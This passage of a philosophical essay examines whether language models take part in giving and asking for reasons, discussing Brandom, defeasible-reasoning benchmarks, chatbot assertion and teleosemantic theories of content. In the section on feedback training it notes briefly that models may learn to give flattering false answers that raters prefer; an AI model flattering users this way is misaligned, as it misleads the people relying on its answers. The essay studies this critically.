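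In a community of only machines, not all of them could be in this position, because "green" would lack its content unless some of them responded to green things. They could not just exchange sensor readings, either. Brandom argues in the same essay that no practice could consist entirely of observation reports, because a report has content only if someone can draw conclusions from it.

### Can simpler abilities add up to reasoning?

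Ten years before the interview, in a chapter on artificial intelligence in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom was more pessimistic about one way of building such a machine. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland had complained that classical AI required programmers to write explicit rules for everything implicit in human skill. Brandom considers a version of the project that avoids this complaint. He starts with abilities that things without language can have, and asks whether an algorithm could combine them into the ability to make claims and give reasons.

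Long division is an example of what Brandom means by combining abilities. Someone who can multiply and subtract needs no other mathematical ability to do it. She only has to carry out the steps in order and go to a different step when the result of a yes-or-no test requires it. Perhaps talking is also a combination of simpler abilities, though a far more complicated one.

Brandom doubts it. Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

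1. Anyone who uses a language must treat some inferences as good and others as bad.
2. Most of these inferences are defeasible, which means that new information can make a good one bad. If someone strikes a dry, well-made match, we can infer that it will light. The inference fails if the match is in a strong electromagnetic field, unless it is also inside a metal cage that blocks the field. The cage makes no difference if there is no oxygen.
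3. Any belief might therefore matter to any inference. Language makes this worse, because speakers can invent new properties without limit. Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so he could change every particle in the universe by switching on his fridge.
4. Nobody can check all their beliefs against all such changes. People who use language must therefore be able to ignore most of what they could consider.
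5. A creature can ignore only what it could attend to, and only a creature with language can attend to properties like being a fridgeon. So only a creature with language has this ability to ignore things.
6. Any set of abilities that was enough for language would therefore include one that already required language, and the construction would assume what it was supposed to explain.

Brandom admits that this argument is not conclusive. It also concerns only whether we can explain reasoning as a combination of non-linguistic abilities, not the broader question of whether computers can reason.

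The difficulty of ignoring things is a version of what computer scientists call the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes originally asked how a system can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action does *not* change. Daniel Dennett used a story about a robot and a bomb to turn this into a philosophical problem about selecting what matters.

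Schaefer attacks the fifth step. A lioness stalking a zebra could attend to indefinitely many things, such as whether a pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra, or whether to spin round three times. She would attend to spinning if a circus fed her for it, but she ignores all this while hunting. Her strategies are also defeasible, because pouncing on a young animal is usually a good way to get food, but not when its large parents are nearby. So an animal without language already copes with a problem like ours, and a theorist may use whatever ability lets it do so to help explain language.

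Lionesses never have to ignore fridgeons, so the two problems are not quite the same. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that ignoring things requires language. Schaefer adds that people don't need a principled reason to overlook most of what they do. Their training, surroundings and interests determine what they attend to, just as a lioness's do.

In 2018 Brandom said that a reasoner need not worry about a possible objection until someone raises it, which suggests a further reply to his own argument. If he is right, the members of a community share the work of noticing what matters, because people who know different things can tell a speaker what she has missed. A machine in such a community would not have to search all its beliefs before each claim, as long as it responded properly to objections. But sharing the work only reduces the problem, because somebody still has to notice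 that an objection is relevant.

The argument also depends on the claim that nobody can produce the ability to ignore irrelevant things by combining simpler abilities. According to Schaefer, Brandom offers little support for this beyond a footnote suggesting that we have no idea how to do it. Neural networks make this a weak reason. A network consists of many arithmetical steps, none of which requires language. If a trained network can ignore what is irrelevant and change its conclusions when it should, then combining simpler abilities can produce this one, even if nobody can explain how.

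### Changing one's mind when the evidence changes

In 2018, Brandom called defeasible reasoning the biggest technical challenge for machines that might join our community or form their own. He granted that neural networks had solved problems that hand-written rules handled badly. He was not sure that this problem was "of the right shape for them to be good at", but much more evidence has become available since then.

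Models have made the clearest progress at ignoring irrelevant information, the ability that Brandom singled out. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests with simple patterns of inference. For example, we may infer that Tweety flies from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and learning that Tweety is a sparrow should not stop us. The newer and larger models generally got such cases right without worked examples. Two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, were right about 75% of the time. Several of the best models did worse on some patterns after seeing examples. These problems are only a few sentences long, so they don't test whether a model can ignore thousands of things it knows, as a person at work must.

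Models have had more trouble withdrawing a conclusion they have already reached. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine language models new facts one at a time and asked after each whether a conclusion still held. The test used invented words such as "Kitylu" so that the models could not rely on memorised facts. Nearly all the models accepted evidence for their current answer more readily than evidence against it. On questions about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right 64% of the time on the easier problems and 55% on the harder ones. Another model, Qwen3-32B, did considerably better when it could reason at length before answering.

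Several models correctly described a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion. In Brandom's terms, it is as if they recognized the loss of an entitlement without withdrawing the commitment. People also keep beliefs against the evidence, and they still count as participants who have made a mistake. So the finding does not rule these models out, but it concerns the skill that Brandom's first condition requires.

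*DeltaLogic* (2026) made minimal changes to the premises of logic problems and found that small models sometimes kept their old answer, sometimes switched to an uncertain answer, and occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same. *ProRAC* (2025) found that models' mistakes in reasoning about actions closely match the frame problem and the related problems of working out an action's indirect effects and the many conditions it depends on.

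*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. Models had to find the counterargument that defeats a conclusion, predict which conclusions an update would change, or construct an argument that overturns a claim. A program checked their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45% of the problems, including 57.5% of the simplest third and 35% of the most complex third. Many models got parts of an answer right without solving the whole problem. The study did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's strongest ones, so the best current systems may do better.

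Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for correct answers. Its success rate on new problems, including types and levels it had not trained on, rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. A neural network can therefore learn a good deal of defeasible reasoning from feedback on its answers. Brandom's suspicion that neural networks are unsuited to this problem now looks much weaker than it did in 2018, although the models are still unreliable on long and complicated cases.

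A model with a perfect score on these tests would still meet only some of the requirements. The tests supply the premises and fix the right answers by formal rules, while in ordinary argument people also dispute which inferences are good. The tests also don't require a model to keep separate scores for several speakers, or to answer later for what it says now. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore Brandom's semantics as a framework for understanding language models, but whether these models really give and ask for reasons is a separate dispute.

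### Thinking without feeling

A machine that met all of Brandom's conditions would be sapient. It would make claims and have reasons for them. Meeting the conditions would not show whether the machine felt anything, because they do not concern feeling.

Suppose such a machine said "I am in pain". This would be a real claim, which could be false, and the machine would have to accept its consequences or withdraw it. Before believing the claim, a listener would need some reason to think that the machine reliably reports its own feelings, and its skill in arguing about copper would not be one. A machine that failed every condition might still feel something, since cats fail most of them and presumably feel a great deal.

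Many philosophers influenced by Kant believe that a being matters morally because it can act for reasons and take responsibility. On that view, a machine that met Brandom's criteria would have a serious claim to moral consideration even if it felt nothing. If a being matters morally because it can suffer, however, Brandom's criteria are the wrong test of moral status.

Brandom's theory of content does not settle which of these views is right, but it does give any full participant some authority over what others may go on asserting. If the machine raised a good objection to something Ana said, she would have to answer it or lose her entitlement to the claim. Showing that switching the machine off was wrong would take a further moral argument.

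## Do today's language models take part in giving and asking for reasons?

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains how language models are made. Developers first train a neural network to predict text. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates which token comes next. Given "To be or not to", it should give "be" a very high probability. An algorithm keeps adjusting the network's numerical weights to improve these estimates, often over trillions of words. The trained network continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good replies. People then rank its answers, and developers adjust it to favour the kind those people prefer.

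An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly on one task. It can search files, run code or send messages, and use the results to choose its next step. It can also save notes and read them later. A chatbot without such notes can draw only on the current conversation, so what it said in earlier ones doesn't affect its answers. This matters for Brandom's account because a speaker remains committed to a claim after making it.

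Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because it only predicts words. The task used to train a system does not fully describe what the system can do afterwards, and the later stages of training reward more than prediction. But they also warn against trusting good test results too quickly, because a model may succeed by a shortcut and fail when the wording changes.

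### The favourable case

Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's semantics suits language models better than theories that start from reference and truth. Their best evidence is that models can make material inferences. A model can go from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" without being given the premise that all apples are fruit, or any rules of logic. It learned the step from texts in which people use these words. Older AI programs had logical rules built in and handled everyday inferences badly. In models, as in Brandom's account of speakers, material inference comes first and formal logic later, and models still make mistakes about strict logical entailment.

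Arai and Tsugawa also use models to answer Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows. A model learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and nothing marks the first as true by meaning and the second as a claim about cattle. This suggests that a system can use language well without separating truths of meaning from other truths. But it doesn't show that danger is part of what "brown cow" means, because Fodor and Lepore can reply that the model, like a person, has learned a claim about cows as well as the meanings of the words.

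The parallel with substitution is weaker. Arai and Tsugawa admit that models do not find singular terms by Brandom's substitution test. They conjecture that the parts of the network that copy or suppress earlier words may play a related role.

For anaphora, they point to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the text. When BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one part of the network links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". The model can make this connection without ever having seen a pig. But Brandom's speakers use pronouns to take up one another's claims. A link between two words does not record who made a claim, so a model would also have to use such links to track which speaker claimed what.

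Arai and Tsugawa think that text-only models fit hyper-inferentialism, which leaves out perception, and that models that also process images could fit Brandom's own strong inferentialism. Most leading models now process images, so the limitation to text may be temporary. It may not have been serious anyway, since Brandom's blind speaker understands "green" without seeing anything green.

In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that relations among concepts cannot give a model's words meaning, and that deference to other speakers cannot replace the intentions a model lacks. Brandom does not explain meaning by speakers' intentions, so he can reject their argument's starting point.

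The favourable case is mistaken about truth. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would probably then say that apples are rainbow-coloured. They conclude that truth, for a model, is consensus between the model and the people who talk to it, and they attribute a consensus theory of truth to Brandom too. But Brandom denies that agreement settles what is true. A child who had only read doctored books would also say that apples were rainbow-coloured, and she would be wrong about apples. The example shows how much a model depends on testimony, but it doesn't show that the model's words are about nothing.

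### Is feedback a sanction?

Arai and Tsugawa also think feedback training is a source of norms, because a poor rating works as a sanction of the kind Brandom describes. Developers can have models rate other models' answers, with no human taking part. If Arai and Tsugawa are right, this is a working example of norms in a purely physical system.

The details of the training make the comparison less convincing. Developers use people's preferences to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Suppose that people preferred answer *a* to answer *b*. Training then increases the quantity

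σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so one answer wins and the other loses even when both are true or both are false. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone treated the answer as incorrect. Raters often prefer an answer because the other one is false, and then they are applying a standard. But they may also prefer a false answer that flatters them, and the model will learn from that preference just as readily.

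Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational agents in Brandom's sense. They mainly offer an account of how models process language, and a system could process language this way without being answerable for anything it produced.

### Following a rule or fitting a pattern

In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) agrees with the article he discusses that models do not understand language. In his view, their outputs fit the patterns of good reasoning, but fitting a pattern is different from following a rule. When adults correct a child's use of a word, they treat her as having made a commitment and as answerable for it. Training merely adjusts a model until it reproduces the patterns. He thinks a model responds to a different kind of norm, which concerns the tokens that tend to occur together, and he denies that it is like a beginner who partly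 grasps the norms of inference.

The distinction applies to people as well. Brandom concluded from cases like Kripke's that no pattern in a person's own behaviour makes her a rule-follower, so he looked to the practice she belongs to. The argument therefore can't show that people have something inside them that a model lacks.

Sambrotta's claim about tokens concerns what goes on inside a model, and some evidence about this counts against him. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) describes experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. It is hard to describe this as responding only to which words go together, but it does not show that a model treats truth as a standard it has to meet.

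In *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, Kublikowski (2025) accepts that AI can draw inferences, but denies that it has the understanding, commitments and entitlements that go with inference in people. He considers the natural objection that a chess program seems to have commitments and entitlements too, because it must make legal moves and may move on its turn. He answers that the program is not conscious.

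That answer departs from Brandom, who does not list consciousness among his conditions. Brandom could say instead that a chess program cannot give a reason for a move or question its opponent's reasons. This is a good answer for chess programs, but language models at least appear to do both.

### One answer under pressure

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested this appearance in November 2025. He asked Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and requested 150 to 200 words. He read the reply as Brandom reads a passage of Hegel, as a set of commitments:

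- Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".
- They also carry risks, such as dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
- Governments should therefore regulate them and not ban them.

Muhammad then challenged these commitments in two ways. First he asked the model to reconsider, using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It replied that these concerns were serious and strengthened the case for regulation, but it still opposed a ban because we regulate social media, games and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad thinks this left a gap in the reasoning. If companies design these products to exploit lonely people, users are choosing less freely than the first answer assumed. The model did not revise that assumption or explain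 why such exploitation calls only for regulation.

For the second test, Muhammad told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model replied that this would be in "significant tension" with its earlier claims and contradict the benefits it had described. It said that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it used only conditional statements and never said that its claim about comfort had been false. He concludes that the model described how someone ought to revise a view without taking responsibility for revising its own.

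The second test is less clear than he suggests. He invented the studies for it, and a careful person might also answer an invented finding with "if". The two claims also don't have to conflict, since a companion could comfort someone tonight and leave her lonelier after a year. The model might have done better to keep its claim about comfort and deny that the comfort was worth the added loneliness.

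An explicit withdrawal would not have shown much either. Developers reward models for acknowledging mistakes, so a model may apologise readily and then continue as before. Muhammad's case therefore depends less on the model's wording than on what happens next. He accepts that people hedge and forget what they said, and that many would have done no better. But other people can later remind a person of her claim, and she has to treat her correction as binding from then on. He thinks it was mostly the reader who connected Claude's three answers into one speaker's position.

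Muhammad calls his test tiny. It consists of one conversation with one model about one question, and he was the only scorekeeper. He did not repeat the conversation or give the same questions to people. The test shows how to apply Brandom's standard to a model's answers, but it is very weak evidence about models in general.

### Proxies, props and toddlers

Several philosophers look for a position between saying that chatbots make assertions and saying that they don't. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that a machine speaks on behalf of someone else. He compares this to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request even though his daughter says the words. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for every fine it issues.

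Williams and Bayne think this works for the police but not for an ordinary chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War, nobody has decided what it should say or endorsed its answer in advance. They also repeat a dilemma from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script only relays another person's assertion, which doesn't describe a chatbot that composes its own answers. A proxy with more freedom makes assertions about what her employer thinks, so she needs the abilities that chatbots are supposed to lack.

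The lack of a responsible speaker has practical effects. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's notion of entitlement to explain what is wrong with text worded more strongly than its evidence supports. Readers take the exaggerated claim as a premise and draw further conclusions from it, and nobody has to answer for those conclusions.

Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots in the same class as calculators, when chatbots seem much closer to speakers. Another difficulty is that people who ask a chatbot for the dose of a medicine expect a true answer and may act on it, whereas children do not expect the cardboard box to put out a fire.

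Sambrotta uses the idea of make-believe to describe a chatbot's outputs as simulated assertions, or "degenerate speech acts". They have the form of assertions, but nobody undertakes the commitment that an assertion normally involves. This label is reasonable for many chatbot replies, but it is not a further argument, because it applies only if we have already decided that the machine cannot undertake commitments.

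Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has not quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she is doing something similar. She may only partly understand the word and have little idea of what other people know. Williams and Bayne think chatbots also have some features of asserters, and others to a limited degree, though not the same ones as toddlers. Green and Michel think nothing can be partly an assertion, just as nobody can partly make a bet. Brandom seems closer to Green and Michel, since he draws a sharp line between creatures that make claims and those that don't.

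Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks much of the disagreement comes from different theories of meaning. Models clearly fall short if meaning requires a speaker who intends to change a hearer's beliefs, but they come much closer if it requires only a role in inference and conversation. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town. It has responded to a correction in a way that helps the conversation, and Leighton thinks we can say this without deciding which theory of meaning is right.

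Leighton calls models norm-sensitive because they adjust their behaviour to the norms of conversation. He denies that they are norm-responsible, which would require them to recognise their claims as their own and to answer for them. Making a claim, in Brandom's sense, means taking responsibility for it, so on Leighton's view today's models do not take part in giving and asking for reasons as Brandom understands it.

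### Is the ability missing, or the recognition?

Sambrotta, Kublikowski and Leighton all trace the failure to something that models lack in themselves. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, explains it by the position that models occupy. He argues that when a person communicates with a model, all the normative activity is on the person's side:

- Only the person who receives an output enforces standards of correctness.
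- Only people are accountable for what happens.
- An output has practical standing only if people take it up.

Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would not change any of this, because being committed to something is a position in a practice, not a capability. He says the same about experiments on introspection. Lindsey, for example, inserted the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity and measured how this influenced the model's reports about its own states. The model showed a limited and very unreliable kind of awareness. Fenoglio thinks even reliable reports would only reveal causes and effects inside the model, without making it answerable for what it reported.

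Brandom also thinks that normative statuses depend on how people treat one another. So if models lack commitments because of their position, people might be able to change that position. Fenoglio calls his conditions structural but leaves open whether future institutions could include machines in a practice of mutual assessment. If they could, his conditions describe our present arrangements rather than a permanent limit on machines.

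Fenoglio's first condition is doubtful in practice, because models point out users' mistakes and developers use models to rate other models' answers. He can reply that these assessments have no force until people accept them. But a person's objections would also have no effect if everyone ignored them, and she could still be right that the others had lost their entitlement.

Holding a chatbot without memory responsible for what it said achieves nothing once the conversation has ended, even if everyone does it. Suppose a traveller misses her train because the chatbot gave her the wrong departure time, and she complains to it the next day. It has no access to the earlier conversation, so it can neither defend what it said nor check whether it said it. If it apologises, it would probably have apologised to someone who had made the story up.

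Suppose a machine had every ability on Brandom's list, but people treated all its outputs as instrument readings. On his account it would apparently have no commitments, since nobody attributes any to it. This may seem wrong, because a speaker can have commitments that others refuse to recognize. Courts in the American South refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people, but enslaved people still made claims and had reasons for them. However, they also held one another to what they said, so they belonged to a practice that the courts could not abolish. A single machine would have no such practice, though a group of machines might.

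Treating someone as a speaker can also help them become one. Parents answer a toddler's "zoo!" as if she had told them something, and correct her when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, even though she is not yet fully a speaker. Our treatment of a machine could likewise affect whether it comes to take part in giving and asking for reasons, provided that correcting it changed its later behaviour. Feedback training does this to some extent, but mostly before the model has any continuing role among the people who will rely on it.

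Butlin and Viebahn think something else is missing. As Williams and Bayne report their view, a speaker must be open to sanctions, which means that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They think chatbots meet the first condition and some may meet the second, but that nothing is good or bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

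They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It seems to meet the first two conditions, but it obviously does not assert anything. Brandom can explain this without mentioning what is good for the thermometer. Like the parrot, it cannot infer anything from "it is 30 degrees", or treat that reading as ruling out frost. The example shows that the first two conditions are not enough, but it does not show that the missing condition is caring.

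### An agent that keeps a record

Imagine an agent that manages the stock of a hospital pharmacy. It keeps a log of every claim it makes, with its reasons and the names of the people it told. On Monday it tells a ward that its stock of an antibiotic will last until Friday. A pharmacist objects that the manufacturer has recalled one of the batches. The agent confirms the recall and withdraws its claim. It then finds in the log that it had advised a colleague not to order more, withdraws that advice too, and informs everyone it had told.

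The agent also holds people to account. When a nurse reports that a shelf is empty, it points out that someone signed for a delivery that morning and asks her to check again. After several bad forecasts, the staff stop relying on the agent's forecasts unless somebody has counted the stock. The agent starts asking for a count before each forecast, and after some months the staff relax their rule.

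This case avoids the problem of the missed train, because the agent can find its earlier claims and respond to complaints about them. It also answers much of Muhammad's objection. The log and the staff's dealings with the agent already connect its statements into one position, so a reader does not have to.

Leighton would find the log unconvincing because he argues that "retrieval is not ownership": stored notes may simply be more text that influences the next output. He says a responsible system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding, and resolve conflicts by defending, revising or withdrawing its claims. The pharmacy agent seems to do all three, but Leighton could answer that it only behaves as if its claims bound it, without recognising that they do.

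It is unclear what this recognition would add. Perhaps an agent that had it would notice conflicts that its instructions never mentioned, or stand by its claims in unfamiliar situations. We could test for these abilities, and a better agent might have them. If recognition is instead a conscious sense of being bound, Brandom's account does not require it. Leighton calls the gap conceptual and says that better training will not close it. But he also says that his analysis concerns current systems and not what machines could ever do, which is easier to defend.

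A log can also make an agent look more responsible than it is. The agent could mark its claim about the antibiotic as withdrawn and, an hour later, cancel an order on the grounds that there was plenty in stock. It would still be relying on the withdrawn claim, a failure that Sadhu and colleagues found in some models. The staff should therefore pay less attention to how the agent words its corrections than to whether its later advice and actions agree with them. This would also be a better test than Muhammad's, because it looks for the effects of a withdrawal on matters that nobody has mentioned.

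The staff would also have to decide what they are holding responsible. If the hospital replaces the model inside the agent and keeps the log, the staff may reasonably expect the new version to answer for the old one's claims, much as a new head of department deals with her predecessor's promises. If the hospital runs two copies that give different forecasts, it is less obvious whether one agent has contradicted itself or two agents disagree. Our existing practice has no rule for this because people cannot be copied.

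Muhammad, Leighton and Fenoglio all insist that people must remain responsible for what AI systems do. This is compatible with holding the agent to its claims. A human pharmacist who gives wrong advice has to correct it, and the hospital may still have to compensate the patient. Similarly, the agent could have to give its colleagues a reason for its claim or withdraw it, while the hospital and the developer remained liable for the harm.

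The agent would have a good claim to take part in giving and asking for reasons about the pharmacy's stock if its actions kept matching its corrections, and if the staff had to answer its objections as it had to answer theirs. It might still be unable to keep a consistent position on whether governments should ban AI companions.

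## Do function-based theories judge the same machines differently?

On a theory like Millikan's, whether the pharmacy agent represents the stock of antibiotic depends on whether some state inside it has the function of corresponding to that stock, not on whether the hospital staff can hold the agent to its claims. Proper functions can come from any process that keeps a thing because of what it does. Millikan already counts learning as such a process, and training may be another, so a machine's states may have proper functions even though machines have no genes or ancestors.

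Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a language model is relevantly similar to natural selection. Arrangements of weights that help the model predict text tend to survive training, much as useful traits survive natural selection. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights towards lower error, but they think this difference doesn't matter because training and natural selection both provide a standard by which a system can work well or badly.

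Biological theorists have little reason to exclude machines from the start. A stricter Darwinian might object that natural selection needs a population that breeds, while training repeatedly changes one network. But learning also changes a single brain, so if this objection ruled out functions that come from training, it would rule out functions that come from learning too. Biological theorists need those functions to explain concepts that people acquire within a lifetime.

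### A model that learned Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a language model that Li and colleagues trained on games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", but not the rules or a picture of the board. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to suggest legal moves with high probability.

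To find out how it did this, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone does not show that the model keeps track of the board, because the activity might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the position from that list.

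The researchers therefore changed the part of the model's activity that seemed to stand for a particular disc, and the model then suggested moves that suited the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. In another test, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games.

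For a biological theorist, the important point is that training kept the states that tracked the discs because they helped the model predict moves. Goldstein and Levinstein use the same point against people who say that a model only predicts words. Representing the world can be a means of predicting words, just as detecting food is a frog's means of staying alive. They do not conclude that language models have beliefs and desires, because they are still uncertain whether the models act on stable goals.

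Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the position on the board. If a clerk at a tournament writes down the wrong square, the model's states will match the board the list describes, not the one on the table, and nothing in the model's training favoured the one on the table. The experiments show that the model represents more than a string of symbols, but a position that anyone could calculate from the string is very different from a city or a disease.

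### Two conditions for referring to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the states of general language models can refer to such things. As Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium*, they claim that these states have intrinsic and not just derived content. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics:

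- The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
- Some process of selection, such as evolution, learning or training, gave the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models meet the first condition fairly easily, because the people who wrote their training texts interacted with the world. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it.

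The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training with human feedback to argue that models meet it. If raters always prefer the more truthful of two answers, the model's states persist because they help it give true answers, so they acquire the function of tracking the facts.

They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in limited areas such as board games. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model needs less memory to track the situation than to store the descriptions.

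Their verdicts on particular systems are as follows:

| System | Do its states refer to the world? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tuned for factual accuracy | Yes | Training kept states that helped it give true answers |
| A model trained only to predict text | Perhaps, in limited areas | Tracking the world can be the most efficient way to predict the text |
| CLIP, which matches pictures with captions | Doubtful | Its training rewards nothing beyond correct matches |
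| SayCan, in which a language model plans a robot's actions | Only as far as the language model's states already did | The robot's successes and failures never change the language model |
| RT-2, a model trained further to control a robot | Yes, if the underlying model's states do, and the further training may add to this | Training keeps states that help it handle objects |

So a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Brandom would agree, though for a different reason, as his examples of the blind speaker and the motion detector show.

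### Facts or raters' opinions?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that later training is a relatively minor procedure. Models were already impressive without it, so it would be odd if this training were what gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. This seems right, since on their view a frog's signal for food has content even though the frog can do very little.

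A more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If they all think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour the states that lead a model to say so. Ratings keep a state in place, and truth matters only when it affects the ratings. Perhaps the states have the function of tracking raters' opinions.

Millikan's solution to the bacteria problem does not help here. The bacteria benefited from reaching low-oxygen water, however they found it. A state in a chatbot survives if the answer gets a good rating, whether or not the answer is true. A defender of the two conditions could reply that different raters make different mistakes, so the facts explain thousands of ratings better than any one set of opinions does. This reply is good for questions that raters can check but poor for errors that nearly everyone shares.

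### If the capital of Poland moved

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines a similar worry about text prediction. Abdou and colleagues found that language models' states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But the way people use colour words also reflects how the colours are related, so the models may be tracking only the words, and their states may resemble the colours as a side effect.

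Williams proposes to settle such cases by asking what a model has to get right to succeed. Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, it adds a particular list of numbers to its state for "Poland", which leads it to answer "Warsaw". Adding the same numbers to its state for "China" leads to "Beijing". Adding the numbers had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results still suggest that the model uses the relation between countries and capitals and does not just happen to mirror it.

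Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to answer factual questions, but right if its task is to give the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks the model's training history determines which task it has. Training on text prediction could never have penalised a likely answer for being false, but later training can reward true answers. He therefore takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent the real world.

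Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next word, from functions it performs by doing so. But success in text prediction always depends on matching the text, even when the text is wrong about the world. The location of Poland's government is further back in the causal chain, much as the bell was further back than the activity in the dog's nerves. The objection therefore seems strong against models trained only to predict ordinary text, and weaker against chatbots that developers have tuned for accuracy.

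### Meaningful words without a contentful state

Grindrod also thinks that text prediction cannot give a model mental content. A model could presumably learn to predict an invented language just as well if none of its words referred to anything. He thinks that we should instead ask whether the model's *outputs* have meaning, and that Millikan's theory of public language allows them to.

On that theory, each new use of a word gets its meaning from the history of useful exchanges that kept the word in circulation, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. Unlike a "Warsaw" that an ant happens to trace on a beach, a language model's "Warsaw" is part of this history, because the model learned from past uses of the word and became sensitive to what led people to use it. The model's sentence about Poland can therefore be meaningful even if nothing inside the model refers to Poland. This would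 also answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from missing intentions.

Grindrod wants to exclude some programs that produce words, such as a very simple one that always chooses the word that most often follows the previous word. He thinks such a program captures too little of why people use the word. But its words also come from ours, so it is hard to see why they should lose their ordinary meanings. The difference seems to be one of degree, and to concern whole sentences more than single words.

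Grindrod's conclusion is plausible but modest. A photocopy of a train timetable is also meaningful, and it can mislead a passenger, but the photocopier has not told anyone when the train leaves. Unlike a photocopier, a language model composes new sentences, but Grindrod sets aside the further question of whether it asserts them.

### Machines without a past

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of a human being. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain why this "Swampman" is a problem for teleosemantics. He would behave like an ordinary person, but he would have no history of evolution or learning, so his states would apparently have no functions or content. Nicholas Shea accepts this result for the moment Swampman appears, but holds that his states can acquire content once he begins to learn from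 his successes and failures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same about a "Swamp LLM", a new network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to a trained model's. Its states would not refer to anything at first, but even a little further training could begin to change this.

Such a coincidence will never happen, but people copy models every day. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) imagines developers giving feedback training to a text predictor that is already so good that none of its weights change. They now have two identical files, only one of which has been through the training. If only feedback training can make a model's words refer, then the words of the trained file and all its later copies refer, while those of the other file and its copies do not, which Søgaard finds absurd.

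A historical theorist can reply that identical things often differ because of their pasts. For example, Joe's map of Eugene was wrong, while José's identical plan was not. Knowing which sheet is the map is useful there, because we should correct the map and not the plan. But nobody would have a reason to use Søgaard's two files differently, and the supposed difference in content would explain nothing about how either performs.

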